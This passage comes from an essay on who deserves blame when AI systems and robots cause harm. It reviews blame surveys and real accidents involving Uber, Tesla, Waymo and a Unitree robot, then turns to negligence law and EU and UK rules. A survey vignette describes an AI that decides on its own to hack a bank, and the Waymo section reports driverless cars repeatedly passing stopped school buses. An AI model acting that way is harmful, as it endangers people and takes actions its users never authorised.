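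The owner's tie to the robot may explain the difference. The robot belongs to the man whose yard it guards, whereas Henry has the same access to the AI as millions of others. Washington and Friedman found the same pattern for pets as for robots, but the reverse for employees. When a security guard attacked the neighbour, people blamed the guard 1.6 points more than his employer. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have judged the AI more like an employee, perhaps because the story describes it as weighing options and making a decision.

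Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when its description suggests a mind. In one experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed a violent cartoon to a three-year-old. With a plain description, they gave the AI 5.8% of the responsibility. When it was described as an AI named Tony that liked to play the guitar, they gave it 10.2%, and the company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Both changes were barely statistically significant, and only because Joo tested for a change in the expected direction.

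These shares are much smaller than the 74 points that the hacking AI received, partly because Joo's participants had to divide 100% among several parties, while Carro and Lagnado's rated each party separately. Converted into shares, the scores of 74 and 50 become 60% for the AI and 40% for Henry. The hacking AI's share is still about ten times that of the plainly described AI, so the answer format cannot explain the whole difference.

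Joo also listed a programmer, the company, its AI team and the government, and respondents assigned them most of the responsibility. But when Carro and Lagnado added a developer, the AI's score hardly changed, so the list of candidates doesn't fully explain the results either. The kind of harm probably matters too, since hacking a bank looks more deliberate than failing to filter a video.

Asking people to divide 100% of the blame can also create an apparent shift, because the machine's share can rise only if someone else's falls. In another of Joo's experiments, people rated each party separately. They again blamed the AI more when it seemed to have a mind, but they did not blame the company less. Nguyen and colleagues had to use shares because courts do, so their results are more useful for predicting verdicts than for measuring how guilty people think each party is.

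None of these experiments involved a household robot acting on an innocent instruction from its owner. If a robot told to clear the table throws away a guest's passport, Washington and Friedman's results suggest that the guest will blame the owner more than the robot, but Carro and Lagnado's suggest the opposite if the guest thinks the robot decided to do it.

### What surveys can establish

Surveys can test what philosophers assume about other people. Sparrow wrote that we usually balk at the idea of a morally responsible robot, but many of Kneer and Christen's participants did not. Surveys can also show whether people feel that nobody is responsible, and roughly how jurors might divide the fault. But the mock jurors decided alone after reading a paragraph, while real jurors hear lawyers and witnesses and deliberate together.

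Carro and Lagnado write that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI chooses the means. But the results do not refute Matthias, who argued that such blame would be unfair, not that people wouldn't assign it. A survey also cannot show that people are wrong to blame machines. Kneer and Christen believe that philosophers broadly agree that it is wrong, but *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues that AI systems can deserve blame.

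Carro and Lagnado's vignettes also leave out how often the AI had done harm before and whether Henry knew, the facts that matter most for the knowledge condition. Someone who gave him 38 points for foresight may have meant that he could foresee some kind of trouble, or that he had a slight chance of foreseeing this theft. Researchers could tell one group that a robot drops one load in fifty and another that it drops one in five thousand. If both groups blamed the father equally, his knowledge of the risk would matter less to them than philosophers assume.

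### Whether public judgment should count in ethics

Followers of Strawson derive responsibility from our practices, so for them surveys are some evidence about responsibility itself. Surveys have a more limited use for philosophers who base responsibility on control and foresight. What an operator "should have foreseen" depends partly on what people can reasonably expect of one another, and surveys can reveal those expectations. If nearly everyone expects the owner of a robot to keep it away from toddlers, an owner can hardly claim that it never occurred to her.

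Lawmakers also have reason to study public opinion, whether or not it is right, because it has consequences. Kneer and Christen warn that people may lose trust in the law if courts keep refusing to punish anyone for harms that the public wants punished. They also warn that companies could exploit people's readiness to blame machines. Joo's experiment suggests that a company could do this by giving its robot a name and a hobby, which is easy to do.

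The case against relying on public judgment starts with the biases in how people assign blame. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue that blame often follows power and stereotypes. They suggest that people may blame a woman for not helping a robot that needs help, because they expect women to be carers, but praise a man for helping it. Their argument is philosophical, and they call for experiments to test it. They also point to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once it has happened. This is a serious problem for surveys about foresight, because participants know from the start that the AI robbed the bank.

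Their literary example is Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to return his friend Jim to slavery because the society around him says so. A survey of Huck's neighbours would have supported this mistaken belief. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, report that people hold drivers mainly responsible even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably avoid. Under the control condition, that blame is unfair no matter how many people agree with it.

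A defender of public judgment can reply that we could discount judgments that change with irrelevant details and keep the rest. Across Carro and Lagnado's experiments, Henry's average blame was between 87 and 93 when he ordered the hacking and between 28 and 50 when he innocently asked for money. This gap remained in every version of the story, which supports the view that a person who orders a harm is more to blame than one whose machine causes it unasked. But Henry's exact score for the innocent request is much less reliable, because it fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the same machine as two components.

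## Who was held to account after accidents with self-driving cars and robots

After a real accident, investigators can often establish what the operator knew and did, details that the stories used in surveys about blame usually leave out. Most of the well-documented accidents involve cars whose drivers were supposed to watch the road while software drove. Prosecutors charged such drivers after deaths in Arizona and Texas. In Florida, a jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver but ordered the carmaker, Tesla, to pay $243 million. Driverless taxis and robots performing in parks have no driver to charge.

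### A test drive in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a fixed route in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide guilt, published its report in 2019. The car had recorded how its software classified Herzberg as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

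| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software works out that she is moving into the car's path, but a built-in delay holds back any braking |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down |
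| 0.02 | Vasquez takes hold of the steering wheel |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

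Uber employed Vasquez because its test cars sometimes made mistakes, so she knew she might have to brake, even though she could hardly have foreseen this sequence of errors. She also had time to brake. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop from 44 mph, so Vasquez could have stopped if she had noticed Herzberg three seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. It found that Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road and that her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and had been checking messages from work.

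The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop watching an automated system. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, its own emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Either Vasquez or Uber could therefore probably have saved Herzberg alone.

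Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter within weeks of her death.

Investigators could trace the machine's part in this accident unusually well because Uber's engineers had divided the software into stages and named its categories. The records showed that the software had classified a woman as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. A VLA that turns images directly into movements produces no such record. After a similar accident with a household robot, investigators would have to reconstruct the robot's mistake with probes and activation patching, provided someone had saved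 the data.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. She argues that the operator can absorb the blame for the system's failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She thinks this often happens to people in Vasquez's position, who are nearest to the accident but may have had little control over it.

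One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion centred on their errors. Elish points out that automation had given pilots few chances to practise flying by hand, and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

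Vasquez fits the description only in part. She had a brake, a steering wheel and enough time to use them, so blaming her was not a mistake. Elish's idea is more useful for judging how the legal system divided the blame. The NTSB criticised several parties, including Arizona for its weak oversight of such tests, but the criminal case concerned only Vasquez. Prosecutors had a practical reason for this, since it is much easier to prove that one woman looked away than that a company's poor safety culture amounted to a crime.

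Blaming the operator can also protect potential victims, because drivers would have less reason to watch the road if they knew that the courts would always blame the carmaker. The objection to making the operator a moral crumple zone is strongest when she could not have done better, or when blaming her means that nobody corrects the design.

### A dropped phone in Florida

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes a crash on 25 April 2019 involving George McGee's Tesla Model S. McGee was driving along a rural road near his home in Key Largo and had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and controls the car's speed. The system limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent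 down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching. At 62 mph, that is about 11 seconds of driving.

The driver testified that he knew the car would not stop for stop signs or traffic lights, and that watching for them was his job. That is enough to meet the knowledge condition, because anyone can foresee that driving through a stop sign at 62 mph may kill someone. But he also believed, wrongly, that Autopilot would stop the car before it hit a parked vehicle. That belief may explain why he thought he could safely reach for his phone, so it matters where he got it.

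McGee said his beliefs came from information about the car and probably from videos, including one of people driving Teslas without their hands on the wheel. There was no evidence that he had seen a Tesla film stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The manual warned drivers to pay full attention and to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the parties disagreed about whether he had read it. The judge let the failure-to-warn claim against Tesla go to trial, partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen, as Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. Tesla also let drivers turn on Autopilot in places where the manual warned against using it, including the road where McGee crashed.

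The car's records showed that it had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but they did not show why it sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, about 46 metres from the Tahoe, and displayed an alert that gave no cause. Tesla and the victims disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. Even the victims' engineering expert did not firmly conclude that the braking should have activated.

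The victims also struggled to get the car's data. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*, they hired a forensic expert who recovered evidence that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. Tesla replied in a later court filing that the judge had rejected the accusation that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Either way, McGee could explain what he had done and believed, but he could not have supplied the car's data, for which everyone depended on Tesla.

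### How the jury divided the fault

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, Reuters (2025) reported. It set compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant and did not have to pay his share of the compensation, because he had already settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

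The sum is therefore a poor measure of how the jurors saw the accident. They thought the driver, McGee, was twice as much at fault as Tesla, and punitive damages make up over four fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay. The jurors found that Tesla had contributed to the accident even though McGee had accepted responsibility "from day one", as Tesla emphasised after the verdict. The judge had said before the trial that McGee's admission that he drove unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

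The victims' lawyers argued that the car lacked a restriction that kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera that checked whether the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla's appeal, argues that none of these features was standard in 2019. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake for objects that aren't there, and the car behind may then hit it. Tesla (2025) argued in its request for a new trial that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, because no car then on sale would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator.

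The victims' experts gave Tesla's causal argument some support. They conceded that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have prevented McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without any automation. The case for better monitoring of drivers is stronger. Autopilot had cut McGee off for inattention 23 times in the three months he owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching it on again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not seriously restrict his access. One of the victims' experts thought a change Tesla made years later, in a recall, would probably have barred him from using Autopilot on the day of the crash.

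If knowing about a risk makes an operator responsible, the same reasoning applies to Tesla. The company could not have predicted this crash, but it had records showing that a particular customer kept ignoring the road.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court applies that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation alone, as Tesla wants, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. The appeal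 was still pending in August 2026.

### Why supervising drivers stop watching

Vasquez and McGee both had to watch a machine that usually needed no help, a task people do badly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the rare double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published a study of 20 drivers. Those whose car steered within its lane and kept its speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month as at the start.

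The problem can get worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because the driver has fewer reasons to look up. Robert Sumwalt, then chair of the NTSB, acknowledged that drivers can become complacent when a system seems very reliable. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also blamed complacency, saying of Autopilot's users in 2018 that "they just get too used to it", according to The Daily Beast.

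Experience can also mislead an operator. If none of McGee's 23 recorded lapses had led to a crash, he might have wrongly concluded that looking away was safe. Twenty-three harmless lapses are even weaker evidence of safety than a maker's 300 harmless test runs. They show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 12% of such lapses end in a crash. They could not rule out a risk of one crash in ten lapses, which would be enormous. The same applies to the owner of a household robot who leaves it alone with a pan of hot oil 23 times without an accident.

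The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, judged the name "Autopilot" misleading. It also concluded that the system gave drivers great confidence while its controls did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla issued a recall in response, and NHTSA later listed 20 further crashes of cars that had received the fix. Tesla's defenders can point to a survey the company commissioned in Germany, in which only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, although 7% of a large fleet is still many cars. Mary Cummings, one of the victims' experts, also admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused people.

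None of this fully excuses the drivers. Someone who stares at an empty road for an hour and then reacts half a second late could hardly have prevented the lapse by trying harder, but a driver who streams a television show or searches the floor for a phone has chosen to do something else. Drivers also make earlier choices while they are still alert, such as whether to leave a phone within reach. Predictable inattention is a reason to blame the maker as well, because it knows how thousands of drivers behave and can design the car accordingly.

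A father who promises to watch his robot carry soup past a toddler should expect his attention to fade too, especially after the robot has done it safely fifty times. A playpen protects the toddler even when the father stops watching.

### A pressed accelerator in Texas

An operator can also use automation as an excuse. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house. Martha Avila, who was 76, died. The driver had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable successor to Autopilot that follows a route through city streets but still requires a driver to watch and take over. He told police that the system was on, that he had changed the music on the touchscreen while making a food delivery, and that he eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into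 Texas home* (2026).

Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, blamed the driver within days. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he wrote that the man had pressed the accelerator all the way down and kept it there even after the crash. The investigators' first findings support the main part of this account, which came from a company with much to lose. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, states that the driver had engaged the system and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph where the limit was 30.

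The driver was therefore right that the automation was engaged, but it may not have been controlling the speed. A driver can overrule part of such a system while it is on, as McGee did with a much lighter push on the pedal. If the preliminary findings hold, the car followed the last instruction it received, which was to accelerate. The system still did not prevent the crash, and the NTSB may yet examine whether a car approaching a house should respond to a fully pressed accelerator.

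The records show the position of the pedal, and according to the arrest affidavit, nobody touched the brake in the last minute. They don't answer the most important question about the driver, which is whether he pushed the accelerator on purpose, mistook it for the brake or lost consciousness with his foot on it. He denied having felt ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches might suggest that he found the system too cautious, but they don't establish what he did that evening.

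The driver's moral responsibility depends on which explanation is true. If he deliberately accelerated to 70 mph on a residential street, he would meet both the knowledge and control conditions. If he fainted without warning, he would meet neither at the moment of the crash, whatever the software was doing. The unknown here is the driver's state of mind, which no interpretability method for neural networks can reveal.

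Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter in early July, before the NTSB published its findings, and a judge set bond. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that Avila's family has also sued. The charge is unproven, and the NTSB has not determined the probable cause, although some headlines in July presented the matter as settled.

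### A taxi without a driver

A passenger in a driverless taxi has even less to do than Vasquez did. The passenger chooses a destination and has no duty to watch the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such taxis in several American cities. Its passengers can ask the car to pull over but have no reason to expect they will need to.

Waymo's crash record is good. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Because such crashes are rare, the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. In an earlier study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected from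 human drivers. Liability claims are a helpful measure because they leave out many crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car and was at fault.

In the autumn of 2025, however, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing to let children on or off, which every American driver learns not to do. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 such incidents by late November, none of which injured a child. At least five of them happened after Waymo said it had updated the software to correct the problem. In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. Further incidents followed, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

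A crash rate could not have revealed this behaviour, because driving past a stopped school bus counts as a crash only if the car hits someone. The rate of traffic violations per mile might have hidden it too. Suppose that a fleet drives a million miles, meets 100 stopped school buses and illegally passes five of them. That is only one violation per 200,000 miles, but it is a failure in one of every 20 encounters with children getting on or off a bus. Makers need to report separate failure rates for situations in which a failure would be especially harmful.

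The passenger is the operator in the sense that she set the car moving, but it would be absurd to blame her when the car passes a school bus. She could not have foreseen it before the first reports, and she had no pedal to press. After the reports, she might have known of the risk, but taking an ordinary taxi would not necessarily have made the children safer. Her role is much like pressing Calderonio's start button, which shows how little responsibility starting a machine can carry. She would still be responsible for what she controls, such as opening a door into the path of a cyclist.

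Accountability therefore moves to the company, which trains, tests, dispatches and updates the cars. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, found nobody to ticket, and contacted the company instead. Unlike a criminal conviction, a recall corrects the whole fleet without establishing that any individual deserves blame, and it can do more to protect children than putting a driver on probation.

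Some accidents would be hard to blame on anyone. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If Waymo's estimate is right, the car did better than a careful person would have. Federal regulators began to investigate whether it should have been going even slower near a school at drop-off time.

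### A kick during a kung-fu show

The best-known recent accident with a humanoid robot took place on 1 June 2026 in a botanical garden in Urumqi, in north-western China. A G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, was performing kung-fu movements at a Children's Day event when it kicked a boy in the stomach. The organisers said he was not seriously hurt and did not need to go to hospital. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes the performance as a programmed routine and suggests that the boy had simply come too close.

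If that is correct, somebody commanded a sequence of kicks and the robot carried it out, so the accident has little to do with black boxes. A scripted kick is among the easiest robot movements to predict. A robot that weighs more than 30 kilograms and has powerful motors in its joints can hurt someone even when it works perfectly. The people who ran the show could have foreseen that a child at a children's festival might step forward, and a rope around the stage would have prevented the injury.

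But the description doesn't make clear how the robot was controlled. "Programmed" could mean that software played back the whole routine, or that a person with a remote control started each move. A learned controller could also have been adjusting the legs to keep the robot balanced while it followed a script. The planned kick would then have been predictable, but its exact height and reach might have varied. Nobody can tell which of these happened from a video alone, without the robot's logs or a detailed statement from the people who ran it. It is also unknown whether anyone was punished or paid compensation.

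The organisers knew that the robot would be kicking and that children would be nearby, whether the kick was scripted, remotely triggered or partly learned, so the uncertainty matters less in their case. Kowal also mentions a robot that accidentally struck a child in the face during a dance show in March. If the organisers had heard of that accident, they had another reason to keep children at a distance.

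### Which accidents reach a courtroom

Few of these accidents lead to a public verdict. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected the use of driver assistance, with about two dozen reported deaths, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. Only a handful have come before a jury. The Benavides trial was the first about a fatal Autopilot crash in which the victim was outside the car. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking, the jury found Tesla not to blame, according to a Marquette University Law School blog post.

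Many other lawsuits are settled privately. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a Model S that had hit a parked fire engine in California with Autopilot on, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The terms are confidential, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), which also describes a pattern of Tesla settling such cases shortly before trial. A company has more reason to settle when it expects to lose, so public verdicts may understate the fault of makers. But lawyers prefer cases with severe injuries and a rich defendant, which can make large awards against makers look more typical than they are. A few verdicts are therefore not enough to work out how often operators deserve the blame.

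The court records leave out drivers who look at their phones and arrive home safely, as well as drivers who prevent a crash by taking over in time. The records therefore can't be used to estimate how dangerous a particular lapse is or how often human supervision works.

Cars are also a special kind of robot because their drivers have passed a test, the road has written rules, and the car records its speed and pedal positions. McGee could not plausibly deny knowing what a stop sign meant. The owner of a household robot needs no licence, and no traffic code tells her how close it may come to a sleeping dog. She usually gives her instruction in words, so there is no pedal record to show what she wanted. If her robot throws away a guest's passport, investigators may have to establish what she said, how the robot's software interpreted it, and whether anyone had told her that the robot sometimes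 ignores the word "not".

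## Legal and military rules for commanding machines that cannot be fully predicted

Courts can apply ordinary negligence law to the owner of a household robot, and legislators and diplomats have begun to write rules for machines that nobody can fully predict. The European Union makes manufacturers pay for more of the harm their machines cause and will require trained people to oversee some systems. The United Kingdom excuses people who let an approved car drive itself, and the Red Cross wants to ban weapons with unpredictable effects. None of these rules requires an operator to predict what a machine will do on a single run. Most of them settle who must pay or whom the state can punish, but not who deserves blame.

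### What negligence law expects people to foresee

A person is negligent, roughly, if she takes less care than a reasonable person would and thereby causes harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Under British law, the exact way the harm happens does not have to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended in an Edinburgh street, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys were exploring it when a lamp fell in and caused an unforeseeable explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp.

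By the same reasoning, a father who has his robot carry hot soup past a toddler cannot defend himself by saying that nobody could have known why the gripper opened. Scalding is a foreseeable result of carrying hot soup near a child, whatever makes the robot drop it.

But people may take some risks that they foresee. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years, so the club knew it could happen again. The House of Lords still found that the club had not been negligent, because the risk was so small. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the same idea as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden $B$ is less than the probability of harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

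$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose the father's robot drops one load in fifty, one drop in ten scalds the child, and a court would value the injury at $30,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $30,000, or $60 per errand, which far outweighs the trouble of putting the toddler in a playpen. If the robot drops only one load in 20,000, the expected loss is 15 cents, and the father's lawyer could argue that leaving the child out of the playpen was reasonable. Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, but it shows that the forecast needed to judge negligence is a failure rate.

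A person can also be negligent in law without being morally at fault. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, although she was doing her best. Lord Denning, one of the judges, accepted that a learner might not be morally at fault but thought she should still be liable, partly because drivers carry insurance. A court might one day treat a first-time user of a household robot the same way, though few owners would have insurance designed for such robots.

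### A claim against the maker

Under product liability law, a maker can be liable even if it was not careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products, including software, that companies first put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Suppose Karin, who lives in Vienna, buys a robot of this kind in 2027 and tells it to clear the table. It picks up a cast-iron pan, swings round and breaks the wrist of her guest, Lena.

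Lena can claim against the robot's manufacturer even though she never bought anything from it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer. If another company supplied the neural network and the network made the robot defective, that company is liable too, and each liable company may have to pay the full amount. She must show that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

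Proving that would be hard with a VLA, but the directive deals with several of her difficulties.

| Difficulty | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| Only the maker has the records | Once Lena has made her claim plausible, the maker must disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to, the court presumes a defect. |
| Nobody outside the company can understand the records | The court can order the maker to present them in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. |
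| Lena cannot say what went wrong inside the robot | The court presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction hurt her during foreseeable use. |
| Proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons | The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely. |

A robot that hits a seated guest with a pan while clearing the table has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way, so Lena may not need to explain the network. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions and protect its trade secrets, and it has to disclose only the evidence it holds. If the robot saved neither its camera images nor its activations, there may be little to disclose, and Lena would have to rely on the presumptions.

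The maker's best defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the maker's control. The test is objective, so it is not enough for the maker to show that it did not know about the defect. If the robot swings wildly whenever its camera is tilted, tests that move the camera could have revealed the defect, and researchers have published such tests since 2025. The defence is more plausible for a combination of circumstances like the one that led to Tom's injury in Porter's care home. EU countries may keep or introduce rules that remove this defence for some products.

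The directive's rule is nearly the opposite of Matthias's view that a maker escapes liability once a machine learns in use. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A firm also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a robot outside the original maker's control, for instance by training it further, and then sells it or puts it to commercial use.

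Suppose Karin had noticed that the camera was crooked and used the robot anyway. Under the directive, her carelessness would not reduce what the maker owes Lena, though national law may let the maker recover some of the money from Karin. If the pan had broken Karin's own wrist, her carelessness could reduce or even cancel her compensation. In either case, she would deserve the same blame for using a robot that she knew was out of order.

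The maker's duty to pay also does not imply that it did wrong, since a company can test a robot thoroughly and still owe Lena for her wrist. One reason for the rule is that the company can spread the cost over all its customers, whereas Lena would bear the whole loss herself. If one robot in 10,000 each year causes an injury worth €50,000, the cost is €5 per robot a year.

Lena could also sue Karin, but the directive does not help her do that. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a person's carelessness had led to what an AI system did. Private users would have faced this presumption only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set conditions that they were required and able to set. The Commission withdrew the proposal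 in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Lena must therefore rely on national law, and would normally have to prove that the crooked camera caused the swing. This may be impossible because the controller is opaque, which can protect a careless operator from liability.

### Immunity for the user-in-charge

The UK has gone further for cars by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she is the "user-in-charge" if an approved self-driving feature is engaged and she is in a position to take control but is not doing so. If the car then runs a red light, she commits no offence. Instead, every approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains.

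The immunity applies only to cars that the government has approved as able to travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring them. A driver who has to watch the road, as Vasquez and McGee did, would not qualify. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, approved cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the approval must specify where and in what circumstances the cars may drive themselves.

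The immunity also has limits:

- It ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed for this runs out, unless the car then breaches certain safety requirements.
- It does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user gets out and leaves the car there.
- It does not apply if the user tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it may not, or knows that somebody else has done so.
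- It does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so she still needs a licence and must be sober.

The user must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, usually by relying on the car's records. If the government has withdrawn the car's approval and she could not reasonably have known, she keeps her protection. This resembles the knowledge condition, but it depends on whether she should have known the car's legal status, not on whether she could have predicted how it would drive.

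Immunity from prosecution does not make someone blameless. Suppose a user-in-charge looks up from her novel and sees that the car is about to hit a cyclist. She has time to brake but goes back to reading. The Act appears to protect her from conviction for how the car drove, but she is still to blame, because she foresaw the harm and could have prevented it. The immunity may be justified, because a law that punished her might also encourage users to intervene when the car is handling the situation better than they would.

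Victims can receive compensation without a conviction. Under an earlier act from 2018, the car's insurer pays them and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Under the same act, a person in charge who is hurt cannot claim from the insurer if the accident was entirely due to her negligence in letting the car begin to drive itself when it was not appropriate. The 2024 act's immunity provisions were not in force when Parliament passed it. In 2025 the government planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

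### Overseers who must understand the machine

The EU's AI Act (2024) takes the opposite approach and gives duties to the person in charge. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it and stop it safely. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

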